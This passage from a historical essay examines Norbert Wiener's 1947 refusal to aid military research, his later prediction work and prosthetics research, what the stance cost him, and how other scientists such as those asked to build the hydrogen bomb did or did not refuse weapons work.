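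Wiener was proud of this and thought his early warnings might have contributed to it. His evidence is his impression of two meetings, which shows that managers were discussing the problem but not that they treated any worker differently as a result.

By 1956 Wiener had become more hopeful about the automatic factory. He now called the work it would replace "an inhuman sort of human labor", and thought that unskilled workers might move up into maintenance and programming. He argued that large-scale immigration had stopped after the First World War, and that the immigrants' grandchildren no longer wanted dead-end factory jobs. The armed services had also trained many young men as technicians, and someone who can look after a radar set can learn to look after an automatic machine. There was a precedent in the telephone exchange, which adopted automatic switching because manual switching threatened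 to need every girl who finished high school.

These reasons make a smooth change possible, but Wiener does not estimate how many maintenance jobs there would be for each factory job lost. He also says little about the person of average ability who had worried him in *Cybernetics*. His optimism did not last. Some fifteen years after *Cybernetics*, he wrote in *God and Golem, Inc.* that unemployment from automation was "no longer conjectural" and had become a serious difficulty.

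### Whether publicity undercuts the refusal

Triclot finds Wiener's position close to contradictory. Wiener speaks as an inventor with a duty towards his invention, yet he knows that inventions no longer come from clever individuals working alone. Triclot asks how one person can be responsible for an invention if society as a whole produces it, and he calls Wiener's solution "fragile".

An inventor who is one of many contributors can't prevent the invention, but the contributors can still share responsibility for it. Wiener writes in *Cybernetics* of "those of us who have contributed" to the new science, which suggests that he saw the responsibility as shared. Each contributor can still decide whether to take part and can warn the public. The duty to warn comes from understanding the machines, so an engineer who had invented nothing would have it too. To that extent, Triclot is right that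 inventors have little special duty left.

This objection does not undermine the 1947 refusal. Wiener had conceded in the letter that the man could get the paper elsewhere, so he was declining to take part in the missile project without claiming to prevent it. A person can reasonably decline to help with something that will happen anyway. The objection does undermine his promise about future publications, which was meant to keep information from the military, because Wiener came to think this was impossible.

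His remark about venal engineers is more problematic. If responsible people must develop cybernetics because worse people would otherwise do it, a scientist could justify joining a missile project in the same way. Wiener clearly did not accept that justification. In the next sentence of *Cybernetics* he advises his colleagues to keep to the fields most remote from war and exploitation, such as physiology and psychology. But he does not say why the argument fails for missiles.

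Wiener's criticisms of secrecy suggest that a conscientious scientist would do less good on a secret project than by publishing on the automatic factory. Someone who publishes can explain the dangers at the same time, whereas someone on a secret project has to keep quiet about it, and compartmentalisation may prevent him from knowing its dangers. He might still do some good by arguing with his superiors.

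Wiener largely followed his own advice. Triclot says Wiener left computer science, where most of the money came from the military or related agencies, and worked on artificial limbs and other aids for disabled people. *Cybernetics* contains an early proposal for an artificial leg with pressure gauges in the joints and the sole. The gauges would set off vibrators against healthy skin, so the wearer could feel where the leg was and walk more steadily on rough ground.

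Yet Wiener's disagreement with Hardy casts doubt on whether any field is safely remote from war. Besides number theory, Hardy had named relativity as a subject without military uses. Heims notes that by then physicists with a bomb in mind were already experimenting with converting matter into energy, which relativity had shown to be possible. Hardy also wrote that the work of the mathematicians he had trained was as useless as his own, at least where he had helped them with it. Wiener, who was one of those mathematicians, soon became an exception through his war work.

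In reply, Wiener wrote that however innocent a mathematician's motives are, he is "as dangerous as a potential armourer" if his work is effective. Wiener is right that good intentions and abstract subjects do not make mathematics harmless. But his conclusion is very broad and gives a pure mathematician little guidance. Publicity will not help, because a mathematician cannot warn the public about uses nobody has thought of. Wiener himself had relied on remoteness in his Princeton talk on prediction theory.

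## What the refusal cost Wiener and whether others followed

### The 1949 book and the vow

Good circumstantial evidence suggests that the missile scientist wanted the wartime report on prediction theory, which went on sale as a book in 1949. In the letter, Wiener describes an NDRC paper that has gone out of print, and ten months later, in the introduction to *Cybernetics*, he describes the prediction report in the same way.

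Publishing the book did not break Wiener's vow, which covered only future work. But it made the material readily available, and in 1947 he had been glad that it was hard to get.

His later papers are harder to reconcile with the vow. The *Bibliography of Norbert Wiener* lists ten items from 1949 to 1959, including the book, with prediction or extrapolation in the title. One is a survey lecture to the 1950 International Congress of Mathematicians, but others contain new mathematics. Wiener studied nonlinear prediction, which is not limited to the weighted sums of his wartime predictor, and with the mathematician Pesi Masani he extended the theory to several related signals at once, such as the three coordinates of an aircraft. In 1956 he contributed a chapter on prediction to a book for engineers. Any of this might help someone aim a weapon, so if the vow covered everything that "may do damage",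 he did not keep it. He had decided long before then that suppression was pointless.

Withholding work in this field could not have achieved much. Wiener had published a six-page paper on statistical extrapolation in a Mexican journal in 1945, before he wrote the letter. *How Large Language Models (LLMs) Extrapolate* (Cao, 2025) recounts that the Soviet mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov had published on the same problem in 1939. Wiener said he did not know Kolmogorov's results until the last week of 1941, when his own report was nearly finished. By Wiener's account, Kolmogorov had worked out how small the average squared error could be, while Wiener had found the predictor that achieves that minimum. Engineers need the predictor, so the American report did add something. But Wiener called the prediction problem "the next thing on the agenda" for mathematicians, which suggests that someone else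 would soon have found the predictor.

Cao also argues that the 1949 edition helped the American state by turning public attention from the atomic bomb to civilian technology, but cites no document showing that anyone intended this. The book would have been a poor way to do it, because it was so technical that, as Cao concedes, it was hardly meant for non-specialists.

### Work for deaf and disabled people

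Wiener's publications support Triclot's statement that he turned to aids for disabled people. In 1949 he published "Sound Communication with the Deaf" and, with L. Levine, a paper in *Science* on sensory prosthesis, which uses a working sense to replace a lost one. For example, a deaf person might feel speech as vibrations on the skin. He published another paper on the subject in 1951 and contributed to a 1962 symposium in Yugoslavia on automatic control in artificial limbs. His biographers Flo Conway and Jim Siegelman, writing in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, trace today's artificial limbs to his prototype of the Boston Arm.

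Triclot's explanation, that Wiener left computer science because the military paid for it, is only partly convincing. Wiener had been publishing with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth since 1943, and their long paper on heart muscle appeared in 1946, so his turn towards medicine began before the letter. He had also done little work on building computers. He wrote a memorandum in 1940 on why computers should be digital, and in 1946 he recommended his collaborator Bigelow to the mathematician John von Neumann, who was starting to build a computer at Princeton. The refusal probably did more to keep Wiener out of a growing field than to end an established career in it.

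### Dyson's account of the break

Wiener continued to have some dealings with government and industry after the atomic attacks, although Freeman Dyson writes in the New York Review of Books that he decided to have nothing more to do with either. After Hiroshima he agreed to speak at the Navy's Harvard conference, though he later withdrew. He gave talks to managers in 1949 and 1952. Dyson himself reports that Wiener advised the Indian government on industrial policy and urged it to found technical institutes.

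Elsewhere in the review, Dyson claims more narrowly that von Neumann would take American government money for his research after the war and Wiener would not. IEEE Technology and Society Magazine's *Speaking Out against Socially Destructive Technologies* (2017) narrows the refusal further, to Department of Defense grants. This version best fits Wiener's explanation to Aiken, which concerned only military associations. Wiener was willing to talk to executives about automatic factories because he wanted to influence how they used them.

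### What it cost him

In *Norbert Wiener and the Counter-Tradition to the Dream of Mastery* (IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 2017), the journalist Doug Hill writes that Wiener's stance seriously damaged his career, finances and reputation. Hill gives no figures for the money, but there is better evidence about the career. *Speaking Out* cites the historian Ronald Kline, who found that American cybernetics in the 1950s settled in two military-funded laboratories, one at MIT and one at the University of Illinois. MIT chose Jerome Wiesner rather than Wiener to head its new cybernetics unit. According to MIT Technology Review, Wiener's opposition to military influence estranged him from many colleagues and from developments in computing.

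But Wiener also lost colleagues for a reason unrelated to the military. In 1951 he broke with Warren McCulloch and the young researchers around him, who had planned to work with Wiener at MIT on the nervous system. Dyson relates the biographers' explanation that Wiener's wife had falsely accused the group of seducing the couple's daughter, but he notes that this story rests on one informant speaking ten years later. Wiener never resumed the collaboration, and Dyson thinks the break ended his hopes of uniting cybernetics with biology. It is therefore hard to say how much of his isolation came from the refusal.

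The letter also benefited Wiener. Dyson says it made him as famous at fifty-two as he had been as a child prodigy, and *Cybernetics* and *The Human Use of Human Beings* became best sellers. Wiener believed that the secrecy and administrative duties of the California post he turned down would have broken him within a few months.

Steve Heims spent several years asking mathematicians and scientists about Wiener's social concerns. Hill quotes what Heims called the typical answer, that Wiener was a great mathematician but an eccentric, and when he began talking about society, "I just couldn't take him seriously." The quotation is Heims's summary of many conversations rather than one person's testimony. It does not show how many colleagues disagreed or that the letter was to blame. Dyson recalls that colleagues at MIT who valued their time had learned to hide when they saw Wiener coming.

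The answer dismisses Wiener for leaving his field but doesn't show where his argument goes wrong. His reply in *I Am a Mathematician* (1956) was reasonable, at least about the bomb. He wrote that the officials who decided to use it were not experts on its wider consequences either, and that some of them had less than a tenth of his contact with foreign scientists.

Dyson criticises Heims's joint biography of Wiener and von Neumann for making Wiener the good genius of peace and von Neumann the evil genius of war. He points to a long, friendly letter about the brain that von Neumann sent Wiener in November 1946. The two men saw little of each other after their paths diverged, but they continued to respect each other.

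### How many scientists refused

The Society for Social Responsibility in Science probably came closest to an organised refusal. Herman Wolk, an Air Force historian writing in Air & Space Forces Magazine in October 1962, says that "a smaller group" joined this pacifist society in 1950, but gives no membership figure. He divides politically active scientists into two main camps, neither defined by a refusal to work on weapons. One campaigned for disarmament and a test ban, and the other accepted the nuclear risk for the sake of deterrence.

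The evidence of reluctance is firmer for the hydrogen bomb. On 19 February 1950, less than three weeks after President Truman announced that the United States would develop it, Professor Kirtley Mather said that some American scientists had taken "an informal vow" against research whose basic purpose was destruction. According to Mather (1950), the AEC was finding it extremely difficult to mobilise the scientists it needed, and universities were not taking on the work. Some scientists had worked on the atomic bomb, despite grave reservations, only because Germany might build one first, and they did not feel the same pressure about the Soviet Union.

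Mather gives no numbers, and a scientist might stay away from the project without taking any vow, because he doubted that the bomb would work or preferred his present job. The reluctance did not last long enough to stop the programme, since the United States tested its first hydrogen device in November 1952.

General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, said some years later, probably at Oppenheimer's 1954 security hearing, that almost every scientist had gone back to government research. After about six months of freedom, he said, they grew restless because the work was "just too exciting". But a history of the scientists' movement, excerpted by the Los Alamos Study Group, says that only a minority were free to choose. Most would have had to change their profession, because the armed services were by then paying for the university laboratories. The book adds that secrecy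 made it easier to stay, because few outsiders knew what a scientist was working on and he did not have to fear their disapproval.

Groves and Mather could both be right. "Government research" includes the Navy's contracts for work with no obvious military use, so a physicist could return to it and still decline to work on the hydrogen bomb. Wiener was stricter and turned down military associations of every kind. For most physicists, doing the same would have meant giving up research. Speyer writes in Dissent that if any considerable number refused military work, their alternative would be to leave science altogether. Wiener had much less to lose by refusing, because he was a mathematician with a permanent post and didn't need an accelerator.

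### Whether refusal is futile

Mather reported the informal vow with little sympathy. He saw nothing to gain if American scientists set themselves up as "master politicians" while the Russians prepared to blow up the country. His objection, along with the ease of replacing one person, makes a strong case that a conscientious scientist does better to stay and argue than to refuse. A few refusals do not delay the weapon, because others do the work, and widespread refusal puts the country dangerously behind a rival whose scientists carry on.

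The claim that refusal is useless assumes that others can easily replace the scientist. Wiener was easy to replace, since the government already had his report. Scientists were harder to replace on the hydrogen bomb in early 1950, if Mather was right about the recruiting. When few people have the necessary skills, even a minority who refuse can delay the work, although delay may achieve little by itself.

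The claim that refusing is dangerous depends on whether the weapon makes the country safer. Wiener argued in the letter that guided missiles only endanger the country that has them, but he did not consider deterrence. A missile that cannot stop an attack may still discourage one by threatening retaliation, and Wolk's second camp accepted the nuclear risk for this reason. Deterrence may fail, but Wiener needed to argue against it.

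Scientists who stayed to argue also had mixed results. Oppenheimer advised against rushing the hydrogen bomb and later lost his security clearance. Matias (2026), reviewing Benjamin Wilson's book *Strange Stability*, retells the story of the physicists Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin, whom later activists took as models of the independent nuclear scientist. The two had sent *Scientific American* a draft supporting a weapon, and its editors steered them into an article opposing it, so their criticism owed a good deal to people outside weapons work.

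Wiener refused in order to keep out of the bombing and to make other scientists think; he did not expect to stop the missile. He was also "most happy" to have had no share in the responsibility for the atomic bomb. In 1963 he called using great powers for base purposes the moral equivalent of "sorcery and simony" (simony is the sale of church offices). If such work is wrong in itself, it is no excuse that someone else will do it.

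This answers the charge of futility but invites another. Speyer asks whether abstaining is a purely personal attempt to escape responsibility. That charge would be fair against someone who only refused quietly, but it is less fair to Wiener, who published his reasons and spent years warning unions and managers about his own inventions. It is unknown how far he persuaded other scientists. Mather does not mention him, and Wolk does not connect the pacifist society to his letter.

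### Later readers

*Speaking Out* presents the scientists' groups of the Vietnam War era as Wiener's legacy, particularly the Union of Concerned Scientists, which two MIT physicists founded in 1969. The Union aimed to redirect research from military technology towards environmental and social problems. Wiener would probably have approved, but the article shows only that the founders shared his aims and worked at the same university, not that he influenced them.

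People close to the work that Wiener's letter criticises have shared it with others. Phillip Rogaway, a computer scientist at the University of California, Davis, gave it to his students as a handout copied from the 1989 edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings*. In August 2013 a retired Los Alamos physicist reprinted it on a blog about the laboratory, where he also wrote that he felt ambivalent about the nuclear weapons technology created there.

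Recent writers on computing more often draw on Wiener's books. *The history of digital ethics* (2025) presents him as someone who warned of artificial intelligence before it had a name. In 2015 Conway and Siegelman guessed, plausibly, that he would have been at odds with every military over intelligent cyberweapons. Cao discusses the letter itself, in an article arguing that a chatbot extrapolates the next word much as Wiener's predictor extrapolated a flight path. Cao suggests that treating messages as time series gave Wiener a way to distance himself from war after Hiroshima. Yet the passages Cao quotes show that Wiener was already treating messages as time series in his 1942 report for the NDRC.
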